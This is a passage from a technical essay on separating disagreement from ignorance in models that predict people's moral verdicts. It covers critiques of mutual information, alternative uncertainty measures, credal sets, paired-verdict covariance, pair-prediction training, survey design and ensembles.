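| Beta(0.1, 0.1), U-shaped | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.042 | 0.208 |

Both versions do what one would hope with the narrow peak and the U-shape. The flat curve is the surprise.

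### Ignorance that looks like disagreement

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, base their main objection on the flat curve, which statisticians commonly use to represent complete ignorance, for instance before any data arrive. All the uncertainty in that state comes from lack of knowledge, so one would expect a high epistemic score. Mutual information instead gives the flat curve 0.28 bits and leaves 0.72 to be read as disagreement. The highest score, 1 bit, goes to a curve with half its mass at exactly 0 and half at exactly 1, even though that curve rules out every kind of disagreement and so represents quite a lot of knowledge.

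Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. It is large when the possible shares lie far from their average, so it is higher for the U-shaped curve, which is concentrated at the two ends, than for the flat curve, which includes many shares close to the average. Older work on reasoning with evidence also distinguishes conflict from ignorance. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2022) distinguish *discord*, a clash between alternatives, from *vacuity*, a lack of evidence. According to *probly*, however, some researchers use "conflict" as another name for aleatoric uncertainty. They mean a conflict between outcomes, while Wimmer and colleagues mean a conflict between hypotheses about the share.

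Suppose a verdict model predicts a flat curve for the taxi ride. It estimates the aleatoric uncertainty at 0.72 bits, three times the true value of 0.24. The curve is consistent with any true value from 0 to 1 bit, and Wimmer and colleagues stress that the expected entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. If the developers collect new labels only for cases whose uncertainty is more than half epistemic, they will skip this one, even though ten verdicts on it would cut the curve's standard deviation from 0.29 to 0.14 or less.

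Wimmer and colleagues also looked for the effect in image classifiers trained on between 1% and 100% of the available data. More training data cannot change how ambiguous the test images are, so a sound estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should not start high and then shrink. The estimate did this in three of four cases, so part of its initial value evidently reflected ignorance. In another test, they shrank images to 3 × 3 pixels and even smaller. Accuracy collapsed, but the epistemic score mostly stayed very low. Results also depended heavily on how the classifier produced its second-order distribution, so the measure probably did not cause all of these failures.

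Another complaint is that mutual information changes when the curve moves sideways without changing shape. The model knows the share as precisely as before, so its epistemic score arguably should not change. The effect is modest. A flat curve over the shares from 0.3 to 0.7 scores 0.039 bits, one of the same width from 0.45 to 0.85 scores 0.043, and one at the edge, from 0 to 0.4, scores 0.068. (Wimmer and colleagues print 0.08 for the second, but the formula gives 0.043.)

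One of their criticisms was mistaken. Wimmer and colleagues claimed that mutual information can violate the principle that spreading a curve out around the same mean should never lower its epistemic score. Their counterexample fails because the two curves it compares have different means. The curve split between 0.45 and 0.95 has a mean of 0.7, while the flat curve has a mean of 0.5. Sale and colleagues, including Wimmer, later proved that mutual information satisfies the principle.

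### What the flat curve's score means

The low score makes more sense if we ask how much knowing the share would help a forecaster. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) defines total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by the loss she can expect when predicting one verdict. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of her best prediction from the curve alone. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss if she first learns the true share. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, which is how much learning the share reduces her expected loss. Logarithmic loss gives the entropy version, and squared error gives the variance version.

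A forecaster who starts with the flat curve often gains little from learning the share. If the share turns out to be 0.4, she still has to guess what the next judge will say. For any share between 0.2 and 0.8, which covers 60% of the flat curve, at least 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain about that judge's verdict. If the curve instead has mass only at 0 and 1, learning the share settles every verdict. The score of 0.28 therefore correctly measures how much knowing the share would improve a prediction of one judge's verdict, but it is a poor measure of how little the forecaster knows about the share.

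This account also bears on whether the epistemic and aleatoric parts should add up to the total uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues argue that a completely ignorant learner should have maximum total and epistemic uncertainty. If both use the same scale and the parts add up, the aleatoric part must be zero. That would mean everybody agrees, which an ignorant learner has no grounds to conclude. They suggest treating the total minus the epistemic part as at best a lower bound on the true disagreement. Sale and colleagues reply that addition is justified when the parts are expected losses, because the loss that knowledge removes and the loss that remains must add up to the original loss. Both positions are coherent, but a reader can safely use the second only by taking the aleatoric part as an average over what the model considers possible, not as a measurement of how divided people are.

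### Other ways to score a curve

Several measures are meant to repair these faults, and the simplest uses the variance, Var(P). Var(P) doesn't change when a curve moves sideways, so the complaint about location no longer applies. But the flat curve still gets only a third of the maximum epistemic score.

In a different paper with the same main title, *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023) measure how far a curve is from having no uncertainty of a given kind. They use the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The epistemic part is the distance to the nearest curve with all its mass at a single share. With two verdicts, this is the average distance of P from its median, and the aleatoric part is the expected size of the minority, which is easy to explain to a user. For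 the flat curve, each part is half its maximum.

The same paper describes a variant by Schweighofer and colleagues that compares possible shares with each other rather than with their mean. It draws two shares independently from the curve and averages the divergence of one from the other. For Beta(a, a) the result is 1/(2a) nats, so the flat curve gets 0.72 bits, the same as its aleatoric part. The measure has no upper limit, so a user cannot read the score as a fraction of a maximum.

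Another option uses a highest-density region, the smallest set of shares that contains a given portion of the curve's mass. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) builds its measures on such regions. The last column below gives the total length of the region that holds 90% of the mass. Variance and distance are rescaled to a maximum of 1.

| Curve | Mutual information (bits) | Variance | Distance | Pairwise divergence (bits) | Length of 90% region |
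|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 7.2 | 0.48 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite | 0 |

Only the length of the region ranks the flat curve first, as Wimmer and colleagues wanted. But it gives a score of zero to the curve with half its mass at 0 and half at 1, because two points have no length. For the taxi ride, the model would wrongly appear to have no epistemic uncertainty when it doesn't know whether everyone condemns the passenger or nobody does.

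Researchers disagree about which curve should score highest for epistemic uncertainty. Sale, Bengs and colleagues argue that it should be the even mixture of 0 and 1, where learning the share would remove all the uncertainty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) proposes another measure based on variance, which peaks at the same mixture. None of the measures it compares meets the requirement that the flat curve score highest. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) uses the same two curves to question that requirement. A high score for the mixture helps tell the taxi ride from the wedding, but a case the model knows nothing about may then look mostly like a divided one.

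The choice of measure may matter less in some other tasks. Sale and colleagues trained groups of five neural networks on one set of images and tested whether the epistemic score was higher for unfamiliar kinds of images. For networks trained on pictures of clothing, with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images, mutual information ranked a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one 89.5% of the time, and variance did so 88.2% of the time. In a test with colour photographs and house numbers, the figures were 76.0% and 76.1%. Detecting unfamiliar images is easier than separating ignorance from disagreement, so these results don't show that the measures are interchangeable for moral verdicts.

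No measure of spread can show whether the curve is right. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* notes that, under its own measures, a more confident model gets a lower epistemic score even when its predictions are badly wrong. If a model confidently predicts a peak at 0.5 for the taxi ride, every column of the table will indicate that the model is certain of the split, even if the split is wrong.

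### Sets without weights

Wimmer and colleagues mention an old objection that a uniform distribution can represent two quite different states of knowledge. One researcher may know that, in a large collection of stories, the share of people who say "wrong" is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If she picks a story at random, the uniform distribution describes her knowledge exactly, and the average entropy of 0.72 bits is a fact about the collection. Another researcher, who has no idea what the stories are about, may choose the same distribution, but for her the 0.72 bits is only a result of having to choose some distribution.

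A credal set avoids that choice because it lists the distributions that remain possible without weighting them. With two verdicts, it is a set of possible values for the share of the population that would say "wrong". The set {0.5} means that exactly half would say "wrong", which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The interval [0, 1] means that any share remains possible, so the entropy could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. When the model has no basis for averaging, reporting that range is more honest than reporting an average of 0.72 bits.

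The natural measure of ignorance is the width of the set. For an interval, this is the upper end minus the lower end, which is 0 for {0.5} and 1 for [0, 1]. With three or more verdicts, width can be defined in several ways. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) uses the *diameter*, the largest disagreement between any two members of the set, in preference to the volume. Suppose that judges may also answer "unsure", and that a model has learned only that nobody will. The possible distributions then form one edge of a triangle. The volume of this set is its area, which is zero and would wrongly indicate complete knowledge, but its diameter is as large as it can be. Moving a set without changing its shape leaves the diameter the same, so the complaint about location does not arise. The same paper reports aleatoric uncertainty as a set of values rather than one number.

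The diameter depends only on the extremes, so the set {0, 1}, which means that people are unanimous one way or the other, has the same diameter as [0, 1]. Many methods also report only the lowest and highest probabilities, or fill in everything between the members. The set {0.04, 0.96} then becomes the interval [0.04, 0.96], which includes 0.5, and the information that people mostly agree is lost. An interval can distinguish the wedding from total ignorance, but it cannot represent knowing that people agree without knowing on what, which a second-order distribution can easily do.

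Giving up weights also makes decisions harder. With a flat curve, the taxi passenger can calculate an expected 50 critics among 100 bystanders and a 20% chance that more than 80% of people would condemn him. With only the interval [0, 1], he knows just that the expected number of critics is between 0 and 100. To choose, he needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case, which ignores how likely that case is.

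Learning can also fail. A set that includes every possible starting opinion never narrows, because for any finite number of verdicts it has some members stubborn enough to go on predicting a probability near 0 and others that go on predicting one near 1. A common remedy is the imprecise Dirichlet model, one of eight approaches that Guo and colleagues survey. It limits how stubborn the members can be. If k of n judges have said "wrong", the probability that the next judge will say "wrong" lies between

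k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s),

where s is a constant chosen in advance. With s = 2 and no verdicts, the interval is [0, 1]. If nine of ten judges condemn the taxi passenger, it shrinks to [0.75, 0.92]. If 500 of 1,000 readers condemn the groom's friend, it is [0.499, 0.501]. The width is s/(n + s), so it depends on how many people have judged the case and not on how divided they are. The interval isn't a margin of error for the population's share, which for 1,000 readers would be wider.

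### One format with two meanings

In machine learning, a wide credal set represents ignorance. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* describes the disagreement between the distributions in the set as ignorance about the ground truth, separate from the randomness within each distribution. Some philosophers use sets of probabilities differently. Bowen, for instance, allows such a set as an attitude to a claim that has no settled answer, and someone can hold that attitude even if they know all the facts.

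For the same case, one of these uses can give a narrow interval and the other a wide one. After 10,000 verdicts on the groom's friend, a model's interval for the share of people who condemn him may run from 0.49 to 0.51. A philosopher who has read all of those verdicts and thinks the question has no answer may have credences in "his silence was wrong" that run from 0.3 to 0.7. The two intervals are compatible, because the model's is about how many people condemn him and the philosopher's is about whether he acted wrongly. More verdicts should narrow the model's interval, but they give her no reason to narrow hers.

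The interval [0.3, 0.7] on its own could therefore mean that somewhere between 30% and 70% of people would call the act wrong, with the exact share unknown, or that no precise degree of confidence fits the question. Confusing the two has the same consequences as misreading a predicted 0.5.

An output format can prevent the confusion if it states what the numbers are probabilities of and why the set is as wide as it is. For the groom's friend, it might report that 49% to 51% of adult readers would call his silence wrong, that the range reflects sampling error in 10,000 verdicts, and that the figures are not degrees of confidence that he acted wrongly. A verdict model trained only on people's answers has no basis for a set of the philosopher's kind. A developer who wants to add one needs an argument about the case, such as a reason to think nothing settles how much the groom's friend owed each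 of his friends.

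## Why one verdict per case is not enough, and what a second adds

A model can output any curve over the possible shares, so someone has to check whether the curve fits the people it describes. One verdict per case cannot settle this, however many cases there are, but a second verdict on each case, from a different judge, settles much of it.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a verdict model cannot distinguish between 1,000 cases and gives each a 0.5 chance of "wrong". Each case has one verdict, from a randomly chosen judge. In a *divided world*, people split evenly on every case, as they do over the groom's friend. In a *unanimous world*, each case is equally likely to be condemned by everybody or by nobody.

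In the divided world, the judge on any one case says "wrong" with probability 0.5, because half of all judges would. In the unanimous world the probability is also 0.5, because that is the chance that everybody condemns the act. Verdicts on different cases are independent in both worlds, so any particular list of 1,000 verdicts, one per case, has the same probability, 0.5^1000, in either world. No statistical test can therefore use such a list to tell the two worlds apart, however many cases it covers.

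The same holds for every other curve. Let P again be the share of people who would say "wrong", now for a case picked at random from the group. The chance of a "wrong" verdict is again q, the mean of the curve. If k of n cases receive the verdict "wrong", the list of verdicts has probability q^k (1 − q)^(n − k), which depends on the curve only through its mean. The narrow peak, the flat curve and the U-shape therefore fit the data equally well.

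Ahdritz and colleagues make this argument about their X-rays, assuming the group is so large that no scan appears twice. The argument also depends on the model being unable to tell the cases apart. A better model might detect that some of the stories take place in Tehran and learn how people there judge them. But developers cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether any such differences remain to be detected.

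### Barber's impossibility result

A learner that can tell every case apart faces a similar obstacle. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) considers a learner that is given a description of each case and one verdict on it, where no case appears twice. For each new case, it must output an interval for the share of people who would say "wrong". The interval must contain the true share at least, say, 90% of the time, whatever the relation between descriptions and verdicts.

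Barber proves that such intervals must also contain the next verdict, counted as 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong", at least 90% of the time. To see why, suppose someone secretly alters the divided world by tossing a coin for each possible case and making everyone's verdict on that case follow the toss. Every true share is now 0 or 1, so valid intervals must extend to those values. But because no case comes up twice, the learner receives the same kind of data in both worlds, so its intervals must extend to those values in the original world too.

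This makes the intervals too wide to be useful. If the true share is 0.5 in every case, 90% intervals must be at least 0.9 long on average, by Barber's formula, which is almost the whole range from 0 to 1. If the true share is 0.96 in every case, they must be at least 0.2 long on average. Neither minimum falls as the number of verdicts grows.

One way around this is to assume, as statisticians often do, that similar cases have similar shares. Verdicts on neighbouring cases then work much like repeated verdicts on one case. This assumption is risky in morality, where a small change to a story can reverse most people's verdicts. For example, two stories about a passenger who accepts a free ride may differ only in whether the city is Toronto or Tehran.

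Checks that use one verdict per case have the same problem. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a criterion called epistemic calibration, which requires that among cases with the same predicted second-order distribution, the share of "wrong" verdicts equal the mean of that distribution. The criterion can catch a model whose average prediction is off when its predicted spread is large. But a model that predicts a sharp peak at 0.5 throughout the unanimous world passes, and so does one that predicts an even mixture of 0 and 1 throughout the divided world. Both models are completely wrong about why the verdicts split, but they pass because the criterion compares the predicted distribution with the frequency of "wrong" verdicts in the whole group, which is 0.5 in both worlds, and not with the true share in each case.

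### The second verdict

Suppose a second judge, also chosen at random, gives a verdict on each case without knowing the first. The two judges agree half the time in the divided world and always in the unanimous one. Ten pairs of verdicts are nearly enough to tell the worlds apart, since the chance that all ten pairs agree in the divided world is 1 in 1,024.

The general result takes two lines. Write Y₁ and Y₂ for the verdicts, with 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong". Given the case, each is 1 with probability P, independently of the other, so the chance that both are 1 is P². Averaging over the group gives

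Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Y₁Y₂] − E[Y₁]E[Y₂] = E[P²] − E[P]² = Var(P).

The covariance of the two verdicts equals the variance of the true shares, so we can compute that variance from data without observing the shares themselves. This variance is the epistemic part of the decomposition in the previous section. The aleatoric part, E[P(1 − P)], is half the rate at which the two judges disagree, so we can compute it from pairs of verdicts too.

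| True shares in the group | Both say "wrong" | Judges disagree | Both say "not wrong" | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.083 |
| Half at 0.1, half at 0.9 | 41% | 18% | 41% | 0.16 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |

Pairs of verdicts determine the mean and variance of the curve but not its shape. A group with half its shares at 0.21 and half at 0.79 has the same covariance as the evenly spread group, so telling them apart requires snapshots of more than two verdicts.

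Small covariances also take many pairs to measure. In the divided world, an estimate of the covariance from n pairs has a standard error of about 0.25/√n, which is 0.025 for 100 pairs and 0.0025 for 10,000. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, find a similar rate for the harder task of checking a model's reported means and variances against pairs. When a little noise is added to the model's outputs, the error of their estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and they prove that no method can make it shrink faster.

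Researchers in some fields cannot collect pairs. Ahdritz and colleagues point out, for example, that a patient's health outcome happens only once. Pairs of moral verdicts are easier to collect, since a researcher can show the same story to as many people as the budget allows. But pairs halve the number of cases that a given number of verdicts can cover, so 10,000 verdicts cover 5,000 cases instead of 10,000.

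### Pair prediction

A covariance over a whole group doesn't help a user who wants to know about one case. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to estimate the covariance for each case. The procedure has five steps.

1. The developers collect two independent verdicts, y₁ and y₂, on each training case x.
2. They train one network to predict y₁ from the case, and y₂ from the case together with y₁. The loss is −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | y₁, x), which is ordinary cross-entropy applied to the pair.
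3. Given a new case, the model predicts p(y), the probability of a verdict y such as "wrong".
4. The program then feeds y back in, as though a human judge had just given that verdict, and the model predicts p(y given y), the probability that a second judge would say the same.
5. The estimated epistemic variance is p(y)·(p(y given y) − p(y)).

The model needs people's verdicts only during training. In use, it makes two predictions for each verdict y. The first is p(y), the probability that a judge says y, and the second is p(y given y), the probability that a second judge says y if the first did. Their product is the model's estimate of the chance that both judges say y, and subtracting p(y)² from it gives the covariance between the two judges' verdicts on y.

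For the groom's friend, a well-trained model starts at 0.5. One reader's blame gives no information about the next reader's verdict, so the second prediction is also 0.5 and the variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the taxi ride, suppose the model assigns equal probability to shares of 0.04 and 0.96. If one person who grew up in Iran condemns the passenger, the higher share becomes much more likely, and the predicted probability that a second would too rises to about 0.92. The variance is 0.5 × (0.92 − 0.5) = 0.21. The paper's title comes from a comparison with students, in which a student who knows the answer gains nothing by looking at a neighbour's work.

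The theoretical basis is a theorem about calibration. A model is *second-order calibrated* if, among the cases it treats alike, the average true share equals its verdict probability and the variance of the true shares equals the variance it reports. With more than two verdicts, the covariances between them must match too. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is first-order calibrated at predicting pairs, the verdict probabilities and variances computed from its predictions are second-order calibrated. Conversely, each second-order calibrated set of predictions corresponds to exactly one calibrated pair model.

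First-order calibration on pairs is ordinary calibration applied to pairs of verdicts instead of single ones. When the model gives a 41% chance that both judges will say "wrong", both should say so in 41% of such cases. If the model meets this requirement, then among cases with a reported variance of at most ε, at least 95% have a true share within √(ε/0.05) of the prediction. For a prediction of 0.5 with a variance of 0.001, the margin is 0.14, so at least 95% of such cases have true shares between 0.36 and 0.64. For the taxi ride, the margin is more than 1, so the bound correctly rules out no possible share.

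Training encourages calibration but doesn't ensure it. Johnson and colleagues therefore add a correction for cases with two possible verdicts, using pairs of verdicts held out from training. If the model predicts q and the true share is p*, the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) has an expected value of (p* − q)², the squared error of the prediction. With only one verdict, the nearest equivalent is (y₁ − q)², whose expected value is (p* − q)² + p*(1 − p*), so the model's error can't be separated from the judges' disagreement. The correction compares the products with the variances the model reported and widens its intervals to match. The resulting intervals need no assumptions about the shares, and Barber's result doesn't rule them out because it applies only to data without repeated verdicts. The guarantee holds on average across cases, so the interval for any particular act can still miss the true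 share.

### The CIFAR-10H test

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. More than 50 people had labelled each photograph, so they could closely estimate the true share of people who would choose each label. They first trained every model on a related set of photographs with three labels each, then trained it further on half of CIFAR-10H and tested it on the other half. The pair models received two randomly selected labels per photograph as a pair, while the other methods received the same two labels as separate examples.

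The main score was the gap between a model's estimated variance and its actual squared error, summed over the ten classes. Lower scores are better. In a harder version of the task, the experimenters added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each photograph.

| Method | Gap | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Gap, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction, Gaussian-process network | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.011 |
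| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.018 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.134 |
| Evidential network | 0.377 | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.387 |
| One network, all spread read as ignorance | 0.076 | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.521 |

The better pair model's estimate of its own error was almost exactly right, and the model classified 94.9% of the photographs correctly, the same as the ensemble. The ensemble's variance was 0.014 in both versions of the task, although its actual error nearly tripled, from 0.053 to 0.148. Its members evidently agreed with one another while making the same mistakes. The network in the last row counted every divided photograph as one it had failed to recognise, so its estimate was more than twice its actual error.

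Models trained to predict pairs sometimes overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, which would mean that hearing one person say "cat" makes the next less likely to say it. The experimenters added a penalty to discourage negative values. In another test, a small language model answered questions about the digits of π in varied wording. The method distinguished digits that the model had not learned from answers that people could phrase in many ways, and it filtered out false statements at least as well as common alternatives did. Both experiments date from 2024 and used small models, and neither involved contested values.

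Later work has extended the method more than it has tested it on people. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, adapt it to numerical outputs such as wind-tunnel measurements, where repeating an experiment is routine. Ciosek and colleagues use pairs to correct the means and variances that an existing model reports. One of their tests used 300 tasks labelling the sentiment of remarks about the weather, each with votes from 20 crowd workers, to find items on which two new workers would disagree. A correction learned from pairs found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items checked, compared with 30.9 for one learned from single labels and 49.8 for knowing the exact vote shares. The votes were real, but they had constructed the model's scores so that only a method using second verdicts could do well. The result therefore doesn't show that an actual model's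 scores contain enough information to correct.

### What counts as an independent second verdict

The covariance formula requires two separate draws from the same verdict distribution. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) notes that researchers commonly assume crowd workers' labels meet this requirement. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns that shares estimated from repeated labels can depend on how researchers collected the labels. Moral surveys can violate the requirement in several ordinary ways, most of which make disagreement look like ignorance.

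The easiest way to get a second verdict is to ask the same person again. Suppose a survey asks each reader of stories like the wedding twice, and everyone holds a firm view. Every pair then agrees, the covariance is 0.25, and the calculation attributes all the uncertainty to ignorance, even though the share is exactly 0.5 in every story. Foglia and colleagues prove more generally that if a developer has one label per case and copies it to make a pair, the covariance equals the total variance, so it can't separate ignorance from indeterminacy.

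Judges can also influence each other. On a public forum, a commenter can read earlier verdicts before posting. If the second commenter copies the first 20% of the time and otherwise decides alone, the covariance in the divided world is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 instead of 0.

Recruitment has a similar effect. Suppose 95% of people over fifty blame the groom's friend, 5% of younger people do, and the two groups are the same size. The covariance between two judges' verdicts is 0 if both are drawn from the whole population, but about 0.2 if the survey company recruits both judges of each story from the same age group. A company that assigns each batch of stories to one local team could produce this result without anybody noticing.

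### One act, two wordings

The wording of a case raises the same problem, but with no neutral solution. Suppose a manager closes part of a failing firm that employs ten people. One wording says that seven keep their jobs, and the other says that three lose theirs. 80% of readers call the closure permissible under the first wording, and 20% do under the second. A survey uses each wording half the time, and the model sees only a neutral summary of the case. It correctly predicts a 0.5 chance of "permissible".

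Consider a case with two equally likely wordings, where a reader says "permissible" with probability 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other. If a research team picks one wording at random and shows it to two readers, the chance that both say "permissible" is (0.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.34, so the covariance is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. On the usual reading, more than a third of the total variance of 0.25 is model ignorance. If the team instead picks a wording separately for each reader, the chance that both say "permissible" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the covariance is 0, and the same reading attributes none of the variance to model ignorance.

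Neither team has made a mistake. If the question is how people judge the closure under the wording in front of them, the model lacks information, and adding the wording to its input would remove the 0.09. If the question is how people judge the closure across both wordings, the model's answer of 0.5 is correct, and the 0.09 is part of the spread in verdicts. The covariance measures variation that the two judges share and the model's input doesn't account for, and this is counted as ignorance, while variation separate to each judge is counted as spread. The division between ignorance and spread therefore depends on what the survey holds fixed.

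A third team might include both wordings in each pair. The chance that both readers say "permissible" is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the covariance is −0.09. A variance cannot be negative, so the team can at least tell from this result that the two verdicts were not independent draws.

Uncertainty that comes from not knowing a rater's values can also be classed as either epistemic or aleatoric. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) measures how much of the uncertainty about a rating disappears when the model is given information about the rater's values. It calls that part "value-epistemic" and counts only the rest as aleatoric. In a survey that draws two readers at random, both parts would count as aleatoric.

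### Crossing people, wordings and sessions

Researchers can also vary everything and separate the sources of variation afterwards, instead of choosing what to hold fixed. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat labelling as measurement and split the variation in labels into parts due to the item, the person, the occasion and the match between person and item. They found evidence of all four in a dataset where several people judged how one sentence relates to another. In their basic model, each item has one true label, and variation from the other three sources is error. An extension allows the true label to differ between people, which suits moral verdicts better because it doesn't treat every minority verdict as mistaken.

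A moral survey would add wording as a factor. Each person judges the closure in two sessions some weeks apart, and a coin toss decides which wording appears each time. The researchers then group pairs of verdicts by what they share and calculate a covariance for each group.

Two invented populations show what a second verdict adds. In the firm population, 20% of people always permit the closure, 20% always condemn it, and 60% always permit it under the first wording and condemn it under the second. In the wavering population, each person says "permissible" with probability 0.8 under the first wording and 0.2 under the second, deciding afresh each time. In both populations, a survey that asks each person once finds that 80% say "permissible" under the first wording and 20% under the second.

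| The two verdicts come from | Firm population | Wavering population |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, wordings picked separately | 0 | 0 |
| Different people, same wording | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One person twice, wordings picked separately | 0.10 | 0 |
| One person twice, same wording | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The top row is the variance due to differences between cases that the model treats alike. This variance should count as model ignorance if the target is the share across all wordings. It is zero here because there is only one case. Subtracting the top row from the second gives the effect of wording, which is 0.09 in both populations. Subtracting the top row from the third gives the stable differences between people, which are 0.10 in the firm population and zero in the wavering one. Subtracting the bottom row from the total variance of 0.25 gives the part that changes from session to session,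 which is zero in the firm population and 0.16 in the wavering one. The remaining 0.06 in the firm population arises because some of its members respond to the wording and others ignore it.

The 0.10 is the most relevant of these parts as evidence of moral indeterminacy, because it reflects opposing verdicts that people keep when they see the case again reworded. The 0.16 may be plain indecision, though some accounts of vagueness also predict that people will waver in borderline cases. A single survey gives 0.5 for both populations.

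The design has practical weaknesses. People who remember their earlier answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes their verdicts look more stable than they are. A longer gap between sessions reduces this effect but gives people time to change their minds for good reasons. The design is also expensive, although nobody has to judge every case as long as each type of pair occurs often enough.

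### Moral datasets with repeated verdicts

Several public datasets already allow part of this analysis, because vote counts are enough when each pair of verdicts comes from two different people. If k of n judges say "wrong", the fraction of pairs in which both say so is k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)), and averaging this over a group of cases estimates E[P²]. Squaring the share k/n instead would exaggerate the model's ignorance, because chance alone makes shares based on only a few votes vary.

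Scruples, the dataset behind Lourie and colleagues' verdict model, gives the count of each verdict for each anecdote. In a companion set of 10,000 pairs of actions, five crowd workers per pair chose the less ethical action. The Scruples anecdotes, like the dilemmas Russo and colleagues used, come from a forum where commenters can read each other's verdicts, so some of the agreement may be copied.

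*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) is much larger, with 292,000 rules of thumb such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Most rules have labels from only one crowd worker, though some have labels from several. Workers also estimated how many people would agree with each rule, but one person's estimate can't replace a second verdict.

Newer datasets tend to release individual labels along with information about the people who gave them. For *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues collected 16,299 labels on 600 texts from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries. Half of the texts were situations from *Social Chemistry 101*. The *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) concerns the safety of chatbot conversations, which overlaps only partly with morality. But in one of its two parts, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations, so researchers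 can compare any two raters across hundreds of items.

| Dataset | Verdicts per case | Judges | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples, anecdotes | Median of 8 | Forum commenters | Counts |
| Scruples, pairs of actions | 5 | Crowd workers | Counts |
| Russo and colleagues | About 32 | Forum commenters | Counts |
| *Social Chemistry 101* | Mostly 1 | Crowd workers | Individual labels with worker codes |
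| *NLPositionality* | About 27 | Volunteers in 87 countries | Individual labels with background |
| *DICES*, smaller part | 123 | Paid raters | Individual labels with background |

None of these datasets randomly assigns wordings across repeat sessions with the same people. A developer can use them to estimate how much a model fails to distinguish between cases, and the individual labels also show whether verdicts vary with age or country. But when verdicts split evenly, the datasets cannot show whether people hold firm, opposing views or would answer differently next month.

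## Ensembles of models that agree or disagree

A developer who has only one verdict per case and can't afford more can train several models on those verdicts and check whether the models agree. The group is called an *ensemble*, and each model is a member. Either result can mislead developers, who usually conclude that people are divided if all the members predict about 0.5, and that the models lack information if the predictions scatter.

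### From several predictions to one curve

Building and using an ensemble takes four steps.

1. The developer chooses what will differ between members. Usually it is the random seed, which sets each network's initial weights and the order of its training stories. Members can also train on different random samples of the stories or have different architectures.
2. The developer trains each member separately, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
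3. Given a new case, each member predicts a verdict probability.
4. The developer treats these predictions as a second-order distribution with equal weight on each. Their average is the ensemble's verdict probability. The entropy of that average then splits, as before, into the members' average entropy and a remainder that measures their disagreement.

Here are two invented ensembles of five members, both with an average of 0.5.

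| Members' probabilities of "wrong" | Total, in bits | Aleatoric part (average entropy) | Epistemic part (disagreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.51, 0.50, 0.52, 0.49 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.05, 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On the usual interpretation, the top row describes a case like the wedding, and the bottom row describes a case that the models know little about. Small ensembles tend to understate disagreement, because a few predictions lie closer to their own average than to the average of a very large ensemble. When the predictions are close together, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying the disagreement by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of members. With five members, the correction adds 25%.

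Kirsch (2024) explains in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that ensembles of this kind approximate a Bayesian calculation. The exact calculation would find the probability of each possible setting of the network's weights, given the data, and use those probabilities to average the predictions of all the settings. This is infeasible for a large network, so an ensemble uses a handful of trained networks in place of the full distribution.

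*Dropout* approximates an ensemble with only one network, which takes less computation. At each training step, the program switches off a random share of the network's units, say 10%, so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Programs normally leave every unit on after training, but Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to keep switching units off at random. The program runs the same story through the network perhaps 50 times, with different units off each time, and the 50 outputs serve as the ensemble's members. However, all of these runs use the same trained weights, and how much their outputs differ depends partly on the share of units the developer chose to switch off.

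### Why agreement should follow the data

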